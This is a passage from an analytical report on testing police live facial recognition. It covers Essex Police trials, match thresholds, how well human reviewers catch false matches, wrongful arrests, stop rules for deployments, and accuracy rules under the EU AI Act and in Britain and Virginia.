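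A local test can also mislead if it is too small. Before its first deployments, Essex Police spent two days in July 2024 testing the system with officers of different ages and ethnicities. The force recorded no false positives at a threshold of 45 and concluded that this setting was safe. Jennings does not give the number of passes. The laboratory later estimated a false alert rate of 1 in 8,300 at that threshold with a watchlist of 1,800. By the rule of three, the force would have needed about 25,000 independent passes without a false alert to show that the rate was no higher than that. It used a threshold of 55 for its deployments.

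### Adding dusk, rain, old photographs and attackers

The laboratory accepts that some people in a crowd don't show their faces, whether deliberately or by accident, but it concentrated on the faces the system processed. A force could keep the laboratory's method and add this behaviour and the other conditions missing from the trial, as follows.

| Condition | How to add it | Extra walks per person | Compare with |
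|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk and darkness | Repeat the walks after sunset with the lamps police would use | 4 | The same person in daylight |
| Rain | Book reserve dates and use the wet ones | 4 | The same person on a dry day |
| Old reference photograph | Replay the video with a picture taken 5 or 10 years earlier | 0 | The same video with a new photograph |
| Poor reference photograph | Replay the video with a shrunken copy | 0 | The same video with the original |
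| Ordinary face covering | Assign a scarf, cap or surgical mask in random order | 3 | The same person without it |
| Lowered or turned head | Give no instruction about where to look | 0 | Passes in which the face was visible |
| Deliberate evasion | Pay a separate group for each walk without an alert | 5 | The same person making no attempt to evade |

The comparisons are within one person because people differ so much. In the laboratory's test, the standard deviation of individual TPIRs was about 18 percentage points. The effect of dusk will vary between people too, perhaps with a standard deviation of 30 points. The margin of error for the average effect is then

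1.96 × 30 ÷ √(number of people)

The margin of error is about six percentage points with 100 people, which is small enough to measure a fall from 89% to 70%, and about 12 points with 25 people. In December, a force can film the same volunteers in daylight and after dark in one afternoon. Staff should measure the light at face height every 15 minutes, because "dusk" can mean anything from a pink sky to near darkness.

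Replaying the video against different photographs takes very little extra work. Volunteers can bring old identity photographs with known dates, and the evaluator can rerun the whole trial with each set. The watchlist should contain only one photograph per person in each run. Otherwise the software will match the better one, and the results won't show the effect of the other.

When testing lowered heads and face coverings, the evaluator should report the true positive identification rate (TPIR) for all logged passes, and separately for passes where a person reviewing the video can see the face. The difference shows how many misses come from faces the camera never captured. People who wear religious veils should take part in their own clothing.

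Members of the evasion group should choose their own methods, within legal and safety limits, because instructions from the evaluator would test only the methods the evaluator had thought of. The evaluator must keep their results out of the main TPIR. Officers in the street should know that the trial is taking place so that they don't arrest anyone for wearing a mask. Separate operators who don't know about the trial can watch the screens and record whether anyone looks suspicious.

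The force can then weight the result for each condition by the share of people it expects to scan in that condition. If 40% of the people it scans will pass after dark, and TPIR is 89% by day and 60% by night, the expected TPIR is 77%. A force that deploys only on summer afternoons can use the daytime figure.

Most forces can't recruit 400 people for every new site, but they can check whether a published result holds there. Essex's policy describes a "blue watchlist" of officers and staff who walk through the crowd to test the system. Suppose 20 of them each pass once, and the force investigates if the system misses seven or more. If the true TPIR is 89%, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about one test in 250. If it is 51%, as in Chelmsford, the force would investigate about 93% of the time.

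## Setting the match threshold, checking alerts and monitoring results

If a trial records every comparison score, a force can work out how many false alerts and missed matches each match threshold would produce before using one in public. Any threshold will still leave some false alerts for people to catch, and accuracy may change later without anyone noticing.

### Choosing a threshold from trial data

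Lowering the threshold finds more people, but each step adds more false alerts than the last. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight, lowering it by 3.5 points roughly doubled the false alert rate. The table applies the laboratory's results to the earlier example of a crowd of 30,000 with 20 listed people. The last two columns compare each threshold with the stricter one above it.

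| Threshold | TPIR | Wrong alerts, watchlist of 18,000 | Extra wrong alerts per extra person found, watchlist of 18,000 | The same, watchlist of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | – | – |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1.5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 5 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 16 | 22 | 2 |
| 45 | 93.8% | 36 | 49 | 5 |

To use the table, a force has to decide how many wrong alerts it would accept to find one more person. A force that would accept three should lower the match threshold no further than 60 with the longer watchlist, but can go down to 50 with the shorter one. If half as many people on the watchlist were in the crowd, every figure in the last two columns would double.

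The force also needs to set a limit on false alerts for the worst-affected group. At threshold 50 with 18,000 images, the laboratory expected a false alert for about 1 in 375 Black women, well above the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000. With 1,800 images, the expected rate was about 1 in 3,700, which the laboratory considered equitable. The errors would still be very uneven, since white volunteers had no false alerts at that threshold.

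Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the police Chief Scientific Adviser, whether to change its match threshold from 55. According to Essex Police, he advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need, and against going above 55 because the force would miss dangerous offenders. Lowering the threshold to 51 would raise the identification rate by 1.7 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 0.23 points, which he thought was not necessarily worth it.

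The 0.23-point increase in the false alert rate applies to the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000, but Essex's watchlists hold about 2,000 images. By the scaling rule, the increase would be 90 times smaller, or about one extra false alert per 39,000 people. Across the 2.6 million faces that Essex had scanned by February 2026, that would mean about 66 more false alerts and about seven more people found.

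However, the laboratory's rate also predicts about 50 false alerts at threshold 55, and Essex recorded four. If lowering the threshold to 51 had increased false alerts in the same proportion as in the laboratory's test, Essex would have had only five more. Finding seven more people would justify five extra false alerts much more easily than 66. The gain could be larger than seven if the system misses as many people as it did in Chelmsford. On the force's own record, the case for staying at 55 is therefore weaker than the advice suggests. Jennings reports that the Cambridge researchers recommended a lower threshold.

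No reasonable threshold prevents every false alert. A threshold of 56 would have prevented one of Essex's false alerts in August 2025, which scored 55.19. Another scored 75.46, although no false alert in the laboratory's test had scored above 61. A threshold high enough to prevent that alert would also have excluded many correct matches.

### Why 0.6 means different things in different products

In an earlier equality assessment, Essex Police said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" because false positives were equitable at that level. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reported that the figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's NeoFace, which Essex did not use. The trade publication ID Tech describes 0.6 as NeoFace's default setting. Essex used Corsight's software and ran all its deployments at 55 on that software's scale.

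The same threshold can produce very different rates of false alerts in different products. Suppose one in a million comparisons between strangers scores above 0.6 in one product, and one in a thousand does in another. With a watchlist of 2,000 and a threshold of 0.6, the first product would wrongly flag 0.2% of passers-by and the second would flag 86%.

A force replacing one product with another should run both on the same footage and watchlist, find the threshold at which each gives an acceptable FPIR, and then compare their TPIRs. Norfolk Police's equality impact assessment records a change from Corsight to NeoFace in January 2026. Anyone who converted a Corsight threshold of 55 to 0.55 would have set NeoFace below the thresholds at which the laboratory found racial disparities in its false alerts.

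### How well people catch the software's mistakes

Police forces rely on people to reject false alerts, but these mistakes are unusually hard to spot. The software has searched thousands of faces for the one most like the probe image, so many of the differences that normally separate two strangers are small or absent. A blurred image makes the task harder because it may not show details, such as a scar or the shape of an ear, that could tell the two people apart in a sharp photograph.

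Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, tested 801 untrained volunteers. They ran four commercial algorithms on good-quality photographs of about 2,000 people. For each algorithm, they sorted pairs of different people into three ranges by the strictest threshold each pair could pass. They took the three highest-scoring pairs from each range and added three pairs of the same person. Each volunteer judged the 12 pairs for one algorithm, with no time limit and without knowing the algorithm's decision.

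| False match rates covered by the range | Different people judged to be the same |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% |

The middle figure is derived from the statistics the study reports. In the strictest range, the error rate also varied by product, from about 17% with the best two algorithms to 29% with the worst, although all four were similarly accurate on their own. A buyer should therefore test the software together with the people who will check its alerts.

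Edakoth and colleagues call the reviewers' poorer performance an unintended consequence of strict settings. It justifies training reviewers, but not lowering the threshold. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers like these would accept about 88 of them. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be ten false matches, and the reviewers would accept about two.

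Reviewers also reject correct matches. The volunteers recognised only 67% of the same-person pairs, counting "not sure" as a rejection, although these were the hardest pairs that the strictest threshold would accept. In the crowd with 18 correct alerts and five false ones, reviewers with these error rates would accept 12 of the correct alerts and one of the false ones, preventing four mistaken approaches but letting six wanted people go.

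Trained police operators may do better than the volunteers, but their task is harder in several ways. They know from the alert that the software has found a match. Street images are worse than the photographs in the study, and a live system can have a false match rate of about 1 in 100 million, far lower than any Edakoth and colleagues tested. Three quarters of the volunteers' pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers suspicious. Essex operators saw about 350 correct alerts and four false ones, so they had good reason to expect the next alert to be correct.

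Essex's record is small, but Jennings's account shows that at least three of the four false alerts led officers to approach or stop the wrong person, so the human check caught at most one.

When Essex replayed its October 2024 footage at a threshold of 0.40, the software flagged four extra people. Some of them may have been lookalikes, and comparing the pictures again cannot rule this out. For a crowd and watchlist of that size, we would expect about eight false alerts at the laboratory's average rate for that threshold, or about one at its rate for white volunteers.

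### When a witness sees the lookalike too

In a retrospective search, an investigator may use a photo line-up to ask a witness to confirm the software's suggested match. The witness's confirmation may not be independent evidence, because the resemblance that caused a false match can also mislead the witness.

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested this with 104 students in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. Each student studied a photograph of a "suspect", sorted eight photographs into those that showed him and those that didn't, and took a one-minute break. The student then saw six photographs, one at a time, and said whether each showed the suspect. Each student did this for six suspects.

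Some line-ups contained the real suspect and five other men, known as fillers. In the rest, the researchers replaced the suspect with the most similar stranger ArcFace found among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. All the photographs showed Black men.

| Sixth photograph | Chose that photograph | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real suspect | 55% | 15% | 30% |
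| Lookalike from 500 photographs | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 photographs | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 photographs | 20% | 42% | 38% |

Students chose the lookalike more than twice as often as the average filler when the lookalike came from the largest collection of photographs. They were also somewhat more confident when they chose someone from these line-ups than when they chose someone from line-ups where the lookalike came from a collection of 5,000.

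A witness's choice is weaker evidence when the lookalike comes from a large database. Suppose that, before the line-up, there is an even chance that the software has found the right man. If a witness chooses him, that probability rises to 87% based on the results for a database of 500 photographs, but only to 73% based on those for 24,000. The Police National Database is far larger, so its lookalikes may be even closer.

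The exact figures are uncertain. The 20% is based on only 21 choices, spread over lookalikes for six suspects, so one very close resemblance could have raised it a lot. The students also chose a minute after seeing the face, whereas real witnesses may wait weeks. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because similarity to the suspect rose with the size of the collection while similarity to the fillers hardly changed.

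Expert reviewers still make mistakes. Argueta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which professional examiners chose correctly from eight candidates about 70% of the time, and another in which more accurate software made the examiners' task harder by returning closer lookalikes. Longer lists also increased false alarms. In the case of Robert Williams, whom police in Michigan wrongly arrested, the software searched 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates, and the examiner picked the ninth.

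### Two arrests that other evidence could have prevented

Argueta and colleagues describe the events that led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff. A search with an image from surveillance video returned an old police photograph of her. Investigators then put an older driving licence photograph of her in a line-up, although a newer one existed, and the victim chose it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit had not mentioned a pregnancy. The court later dismissed the charges. Checking how she looked on the day of the crime would have provided better evidence than a second comparison of faces.

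Alain Vizcay Osorio's case shows the danger of acting without such a check. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. His lawsuit alleges that the detective relied only on a facial recognition match, although department policy allowed such matches only as leads.

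In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court has not yet decided whether the detective did what the suit alleges. If he did, the department already had the right rule and needed a way to enforce it, such as requiring a supervisor to see the independent evidence before approving an arrest.

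According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, over a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years have involved facial recognition. This count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests followed a match or how many innocent people were arrested but never proved the mistake.

### What a deployment log leaves out

Officers usually discover false alerts but not misses, so an alert log can be hard to interpret. In June 2026, the Essex Police website listed one deployment with 16 alerts from 11,776 faces and another with three alerts from 22,101, using watchlists of almost the same length. The published figures do not show whether the system missed more people at the second deployment or fewer wanted people walked past.

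Outcome reviews have the same limitation. Essex now reviews alerts and interventions every quarter by age, gender and ethnicity. These reviews could reveal that false alerts fall mainly on one group, but they can't show whether the system recognises some groups more often than others, the bias both British studies tested for. People the system missed don't appear in the data, and Essex doesn't normally record the demographic makeup of its watchlists.

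Even the visible errors need clear definitions. One Essex entry records 15 alerts, none incorrect, but one incorrect intervention. Officers may have approached the wrong person after a correct alert, or someone may have filled in the form wrongly. A force that publishes only its number of false alerts would leave out this intervention.

Totals can be wrong too. The Essex website gives four false alerts in "more than 108,000 faces scanned", while Jennings gives 2,586,230 faces for the same 76 deployments. The website also equates a risk of less than 0.2% with fewer than one false alert in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is 1 in 500. It attributes all four errors to poor-quality images, although Jennings describes one image as reasonable quality and another as a large file showing a face in profile.

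### The Essex pause and restart

Essex Police began regular deployments in August 2024 and had one false alert in its first 1.7 million faces, according to figures it gave Computer Weekly. It then had three in nine days and stopped deployments on 26 August 2025. Stopping was reasonable. If the force scanned, say, 150,000 faces in those nine days, its earlier rate would have produced three or more false alerts in only about one in 10,000 such periods. The College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000 would have allowed 150 false alerts. A force therefore needs a stop rule based on its own record as well as the national limit.

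Accounts differ on the reason for the pause. Jennings links it to the three false alerts but also lists it among the responses to the Cambridge study. The force's later summary mentions only that study, and a spokesperson told Liberty Investigates that the reason was potential bias. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reported that the public learned of the pause from an audit document that the data protection regulator published. The reason determines what has to change before a restart. Rejecting tiny reference images may prevent false alerts but does little about wanted people the system misses.

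During the pause, Corsight changed its algorithm, and Essex raised the minimum face sizes and consulted Taylor and its Data Ethics Committee, which advised a plan for regular testing of the algorithm. The force kept the threshold at 55. According to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, the force believed the update had corrected the bias. The most direct check would have been to repeat the Chelmsford trial with the changed software, but Jennings does not report a repeat.

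Essex Police resumed live facial recognition deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, which draws on a company announcement, reports 57 arrests and no false matches for the first 22 deployments.

| | Before the pause | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 76 | 22 |
| Faces scanned | 2,586,230 | 353,000 |
| Alerts | about 350 | 173 |
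| False alerts | 4 | 0 |
| Arrests | 120 | 57 |
| Alerts per deployment | 4.6 | 7.9 |

The rise in alerts per deployment is encouraging, but it could come from a longer or more local watchlist as well as from better software and lenses, which should find more people. Only tests with known people would show whether the system now misses fewer people on the watchlist.

### What "no false matches" establishes

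Zero false alerts in 353,000 independent passes would put the 95% upper bound on the false alert rate at about 1 in 118,000, by the rule of three. This is good evidence that the rate in Essex is well below the College's limit. It also suggests that the laboratory's average overstates the risk there, since that average implies about seven false alerts for watchlists of the size Essex has used since the restart.

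The force saw no false alerts in 353,000 faces after the pause, but this doesn't show that the changes made during the pause reduced false alerts. The earlier rate was about 1 in 650,000 faces, so even without any improvement the force would have had a 58% chance of seeing none. To show an improvement, it would need to scan about 1.9 million faces without a false alert, which would take about 120 deployments of the recent size.

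The figure of zero false alerts also depends partly on human judgement. Officers intervened after 143 of the 173 alerts. For the other 30, it's unclear from the announcement how the force knew the match was right. If operators decided by comparing the pictures, some of those alerts could have been for lookalikes.

The system may still have missed many people. With 173 correct alerts, it would have missed about 21 people if its TPIR was 89%, as in the laboratory's test, or about 168 if it was 51%, as in Chelmsford.

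### Test passes, records and stop rules

Regular test passes fill this gap. Police can run the 20-person check from the previous section at every deployment, with different staff each time. Their reference photographs should be as old and as poor as those on the ordinary watchlist, because new, clear ones would make the system look better than it is. Operators should not know who is taking part or when.

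A single day's check can detect a collapse in performance but not a gradual decline. If the true-positive identification rate (TPIR) fell from 89% to 75%, the system would miss seven or more of 20 people only about one time in five. Pooling ten deployments gives 200 passes. A force that investigates after 36 or more misses in 200 would detect the same fall about 99% of the time, and would investigate unnecessarily less than 1% of the time if the passes are independent.

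Staff need a separate baseline for results after dark, so they should record the light at face height along with the camera positions, lenses, exposure, minimum face size, software version, threshold and watchlist size. They should also keep the score of every alert, the operator's decision and how officers confirmed the person's identity. Without these records, a force can't tell whether to respond to a fall in TPIR by fixing the lighting or by asking the supplier to investigate.

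An update requires a new test even if the supplier calls it an improvement, because it can shift every comparison score. The force should keep a standard set of footage, filmed with volunteers' consent, and run the old and new versions on it. Suppose that, in 400 passes at the same FPIR, the new version finds 30 people the old one missed and misses 10 the old one found. TPIR has risen by five percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points. The evaluator should look at the 10 new misses, since they may all involve the same group or the same kind of light. The force should then run a short street test to check the cameras and the live processing.

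Operators need testing as well. False alerts are too rare in live use to show whether an operator would catch one, so the force can mix recorded lookalikes with correct matches in a training exercise and count how often operators accept a lookalike and how often they reject a correct match.

The force should set its stop rules before the first deployment, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. The numbers below are suggestions for a force with a record like Essex's.

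| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Seven or more misses in 20 test passes | End the deployment; check the cameras, light and reference photographs |
| 36 or more misses in the last 200 test passes | Pause until a replay or street test finds the cause |
| Officers stop the wrong person | Review the images, score and operator's decision before the next deployment |
| Three false alerts within 200,000 faces | Pause all deployments |
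| New software, camera, lens or minimum face size | Retest and choose the threshold again before live use |

At Essex's false-alert rate before the pause, about one in 250 batches of 200,000 faces would produce three false alerts by chance alone. Someone outside the deployment team should decide when to restart, after seeing the results of a new test that covers the fault that caused the pause.

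## What laws and technical standards require today

Few laws specify which tests the police must run or what result is good enough. Of the four sets of testing rules in the table, only the British one binds any police force today. The European Union's main accuracy requirements apply from December 2027, Virginia's rule expired in July 2026, and the ISO/IEC standard is voluntary.

| | EU AI Act | England and Wales | Virginia, 2022–2026 | ISO/IEC 9868 |
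|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a test required? | Yes | In effect, for bias | Yes | Yes, for anyone claiming to conform |
| Under which conditions? | Those of the intended use | Not specified | At least one relevant NIST dataset | Those of the intended use, as far as possible |
| Against which attacks? | Poisoned data and adversarial inputs, where appropriate | None named | None | Presentation attacks |
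| Who tests? | The supplier; an authority may check | The force or an independent tester | NIST | The supplier and the police, with a clause on outside evaluation |
| To what figure? | None | Guidance suggests at most 1 false alert in 1,000 | 98% true positives | "Sufficient" for the use |
| What must be published? | No test results for police systems | No specific duty to publish the test | A yearly report on use, with any outside test data | Documents go to the buyer |

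None of the three laws limits how many people a system may miss in poor light or in disguise.

### Accuracy and attacks under the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act classes software that identifies people at a distance as "high-risk". Article 15 requires such systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but the Act gives no figure. Under Article 9, suppliers test their systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance. They must also state the accuracy in the instructions for use, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A supplier that knows its system finds far fewer people after dusk would have to tell the buyer, but could still sell the system if the authorities accepted that level as appropriate.

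*The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) cites the Act's preamble, which recognises that technical inaccuracies can lead to biased results, especially by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. The preamble helps courts interpret the Act, but it doesn't set a maximum gap in accuracy between groups.

Article 15 is unusual in naming attacks on the software itself. Where appropriate, suppliers need measures against poisoned training data, tampered ready-made networks and inputs designed to make a model give a wrong answer. This clearly covers glasses with a computed pattern. It is debatable whether it also covers a silicone mask or a scarf pulled up to avoid a camera. Both can be used to cause a wrong answer deliberately, but the article doesn't mention disguises, and a supplier could argue that a covered face exploits no weakness in the software.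 The Act also sets no maximum success rate for any attack, so police buyers could not infer from a system's approval how often people concealing their identity get past it.

Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police where it considers this disproportionate. The reviewer study by Edakoth and colleagues gives a rough idea of the effect. One untrained reviewer accepted 21% of the closest lookalikes, so if two reviewers made errors independently, both would accept about 4%. But both would recognise only about 45% of the hardest correct matches, compared with 67% for one reviewer. The gain and the loss would probably both be smaller in practice, because a pair of faces that misleads one person will often mislead another.

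### Who checks the supplier's work

Before selling a high-risk system, a supplier must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. Article 43 lets suppliers of biometric identification systems assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or specifications issued by the European Commission. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has formally recognised as a way of meeting a law.

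In all other cases, an outside body examines the system. For police systems, that body is a national supervisory authority, which may be the data protection regulator. It can ask the supplier for further tests, and must run its own if the supplier's tests don't satisfy it. This could be a strong safeguard, but only if the authority has staff who can carry out tests such as filming volunteers at dusk or attacking a neural network.

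Harmonised standards could supply much of the detail missing from Article 15, such as how to measure accuracy in a crowd. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, were due to deliver them in 2025 but fell behind. The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the requirements. Until the EU recognises a standard that covers Article 15 or issues its own specifications, providers of these systems cannot assess their own compliance.

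Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, introduced the postponement. According to the National Law Review, it moved the deadline for high-risk uses such as law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated it from a larger package so that the new dates would take effect in time.

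Software already in use may have even longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarifies the grace period for existing systems. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules apply to an existing system only after its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Tracol counts 16 member states whose police already run retrospective searches. Police in some of these states could use the same software for years before anyone has to show that it meets Article 15.

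### The EU's limits on live police use

Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned police from identifying people in real time in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. Tracol calls this a partial ban with many broad exceptions.

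It is unclear exactly what the ban covers. Identification counts as real-time if it happens without "significant delay", but Tracol points out that the Act does not define this term, so authorities have to judge each case. A police force that records a street and searches the video later may fall under the looser rules for retrospective use.

When police use an exception, the limit on who they can look for may reduce false alerts more than any accuracy rule. Article 5 allows live use only to confirm the identity of specifically targeted people, which suggests much shorter watchlists than those in Britain. By the scaling rule, cutting a watchlist from 18,000 images to ten would reduce false alerts by a factor of 1,800. But the share of alerts that are correct would not necessarily improve, because fewer listed people would walk past.

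Until December 2027, a country can authorise live facial recognition under one of the exceptions without Article 15 requiring any accuracy test. Other EU law, such as the data protection rules for police, still applies.

The public will learn little about accuracy from the Act. Suppliers and police register law enforcement systems in a non-public section of the EU database, and the entries omit the instructions for use, which contain the accuracy figures. National authorities report each year on live use, and the Commission publishes combined figures. Counts of searches are a poor measure of errors. Tracol reports, for example, that Austrian police used their software 581 times and identified 83 suspects, but these figures don't show how many of the other 498 searches missed the right person.

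### What British law requires

No UK statute sets an accuracy figure for police facial recognition. The closest thing to a testing requirement is the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, under which public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition in South Wales, the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached the public sector equality duty. The force had never tried to find out, by its own tests or through an independent check, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential. The judges understood the commercial reasons for this, but held that it did not relieve the force of its own duty. They did not find that the software was biased.

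According to Tracol, the court also found the use of the technology proportionate but the rules too vague, because they gave officers too much discretion over where to use it and whom to put on the watchlist.

After *Bridges*, a force that buys facial recognition without checking it for bias risks losing in court. But the judgment doesn't specify a test method, a sample size, a maximum gap in accuracy between groups or the image conditions to test. Forces still have a reason to test more than clear photographs, because the public sector equality duty covers age, disability and religion as well as race and sex. A test in which every volunteer is bare-faced and looks straight ahead reveals little about how well the system works on women who wear veils or people who cannot hold their heads up.

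The College of Policing suggests a limit of 1 false alert per 1,000 passers-by, but this is guidance, and a force can depart from it with good reason. The limit is also very loose compared with current performance. It would have allowed the Metropolitan Police about 3,000 false alerts in 2025, when the force counted 12 from more than 3 million faces, according to The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*.

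The guidance sets no minimum TPIR, so a van with a badly focused camera could easily stay within the limit on false alerts. The limit also leaves open which evidence counts. The false alert rate in the Chelmsford trial was about 1 in 375, well above the limit, while the rate in Essex Police's own deployments was far below it.

In 2026 the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy without raising the standard for testing. Shaun Thompson, whom the force had wrongly stopped, and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch had argued that the policy left officers too much discretion. The judges said they had heard "no developed or meaningful challenge on discrimination grounds", so the ruling gives little guidance on how much testing the equality duty demands.

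Thompson's case shows a weakness of average error rates. The Record reports that the system mistook him for his brother, who was on the watchlist. Close relatives can look far more alike than strangers, but neither the equality duty nor the College's figure requires a separate test with relatives.

British rules are also weak on publication. The general equality duty doesn't require a police force to publish its test report, and regulators can learn of problems late. In December 2025 the government released tests of the software used to search the Police National Database, which showed more false positives for Black women. *UK reconsiders facial-recognition regulatory regime after evidence of bias* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office was disappointed to have only recently learned about "historical bias" in the system. The Office was one of five bodies that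 helped oversee police facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

### What the November 2026 proposals would change

On 4 November 2026 the government promised a new legal framework. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says a single independent body will take over and expand the existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. If a force refuses to comply, the body could seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology. The government will also write a statutory code of practice that all forces must follow.

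The clearest promise on testing is about bias by age, gender or race, for which the Home Office says law enforcement technologies must be "rigorously and independently tested". This would turn the main lesson of *Bridges* into an explicit rule. The Home Office's announcement doesn't mention disability or religion, or tests with poor images, disguises or adversarial inputs.

A bias test can't replace those tests. Suppose a system finds 90% of people on a watchlist by day and 30% after dark, and these rates are the same for every group. It would pass a bias test in both conditions, even though it would miss most of the people on the list at night. A bias test also wouldn't detect an attack that worked equally well for every group.

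The same announcement describes a new algorithm for retrospective searches as "highly accurate and without bias", and says forces can start using it in 2027. It doesn't give the smallest difference between groups that the tests could have detected. The Home Office also says that independent testers have examined the algorithm in the government-funded vans. Given the Chelmsford result, a force would be wise to test the vans' cameras and settings too.

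William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November but found them short of detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how "national technological and operational standards" will emerge, who will judge whether a particular use works, and which safeguards will go into the act and which into the code. These questions matter because forces work in different ways, as Webster has seen at live deployments.

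The answers should come with the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when Webster wrote. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the bill would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding uses in England and Wales. On 25 November the House of Commons opened an inquiry into police technology, which will include a plan for a new National Police Service to buy technology centrally, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). Central purchasing could make it easier to hold every supplier to the same tests, but it could also spread a weakness nobody had tested for to every force at once.

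### The United States has no general accuracy rule

No general federal law in the United States sets a minimum accuracy for police facial recognition. Tracol cites a 2024 report by the US Commission on Civil Rights, which found no explicit laws governing federal use and no comprehensive data on the accuracy of the systems law enforcement uses. NIST tests many algorithms, but suppliers submit them voluntarily and NIST doesn't approve products for police use.

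Federal regulators can act against false advertising. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, barred IntelliVision from falsely claiming that its software was free of gender and racial bias. This power gives suppliers a reason to be careful about their claims, but it doesn't require them or the police to test the software.

States have filled part of the gap. Washington State's 2020 law requires agencies to test facial recognition "in operational conditions" before using it for decisions with legal effects. Testing in those conditions is closer to a street trial than a benchmark is. Agencies must also explain how they will handle independently measured error rates above 1%. If the 1% refers to false alerts, it is a weak safeguard for live use, because that rate would produce 300 false alerts in a crowd of 30,000.

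### Virginia's 98% rule and what it left untested

Virginia became the first state to require a NIST evaluation for police facial recognition, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* set out the test for campus police. An algorithm needed a true positive rate of at least 98% on "one or more datasets relevant to the application" in a NIST report, and "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. Suppliers had to submit new NIST results every year. The same rule applied to local and state police.

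Virginia's 98% accuracy rule is no longer in force. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists the 2022 act behind the rule as expiring on 1 July 2026. Campus police now need a statute that expressly authorises them to buy or use the technology, and the current text contains no accuracy figure. The update also describes the old rule as requiring 98% "across all demographic groups", which is stricter than the act, because the act applied the 98% to a whole dataset and gave no number for the differences between groups.

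Officials had wide discretion in applying the 98% figure. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) approved algorithms that scored 98% either on at least five of NIST's datasets for verification, in which the software compares a photograph with one claimed identity, or on three datasets for searching a database.

Neither route properly controlled false matches in police searches. For the search route, the directive used results for the top-ranked candidate with a threshold of zero, where the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is always 100%. An algorithm could meet the requirement even if it scored strangers in some searches as high as the right person in others.

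NIST reports verification results at a fixed false match rate, often 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million comparisons. But even at 1 in a million, a search of a million photographs would return at least one stranger about 63% of the time when the person being searched for was not in the database.

Whether an algorithm qualified also depended on the dataset. The algorithms that reached about 95% on profile views would have failed a 98% requirement for those images but could still qualify on easier ones. Virginia's rule didn't require tests on blurred CCTV stills, disguises, adversarial patterns or altered reference images.

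Virginia's approved list included two algorithms from Corsight, whose software missed about half the people on the watchlist in Chelmsford. Virginia may still have been right to approve them, because the versions may have differed and the state barred police from using the technology to track an identified person in public in real time. But an official who saw only the approved list could not have predicted the Chelmsford result.

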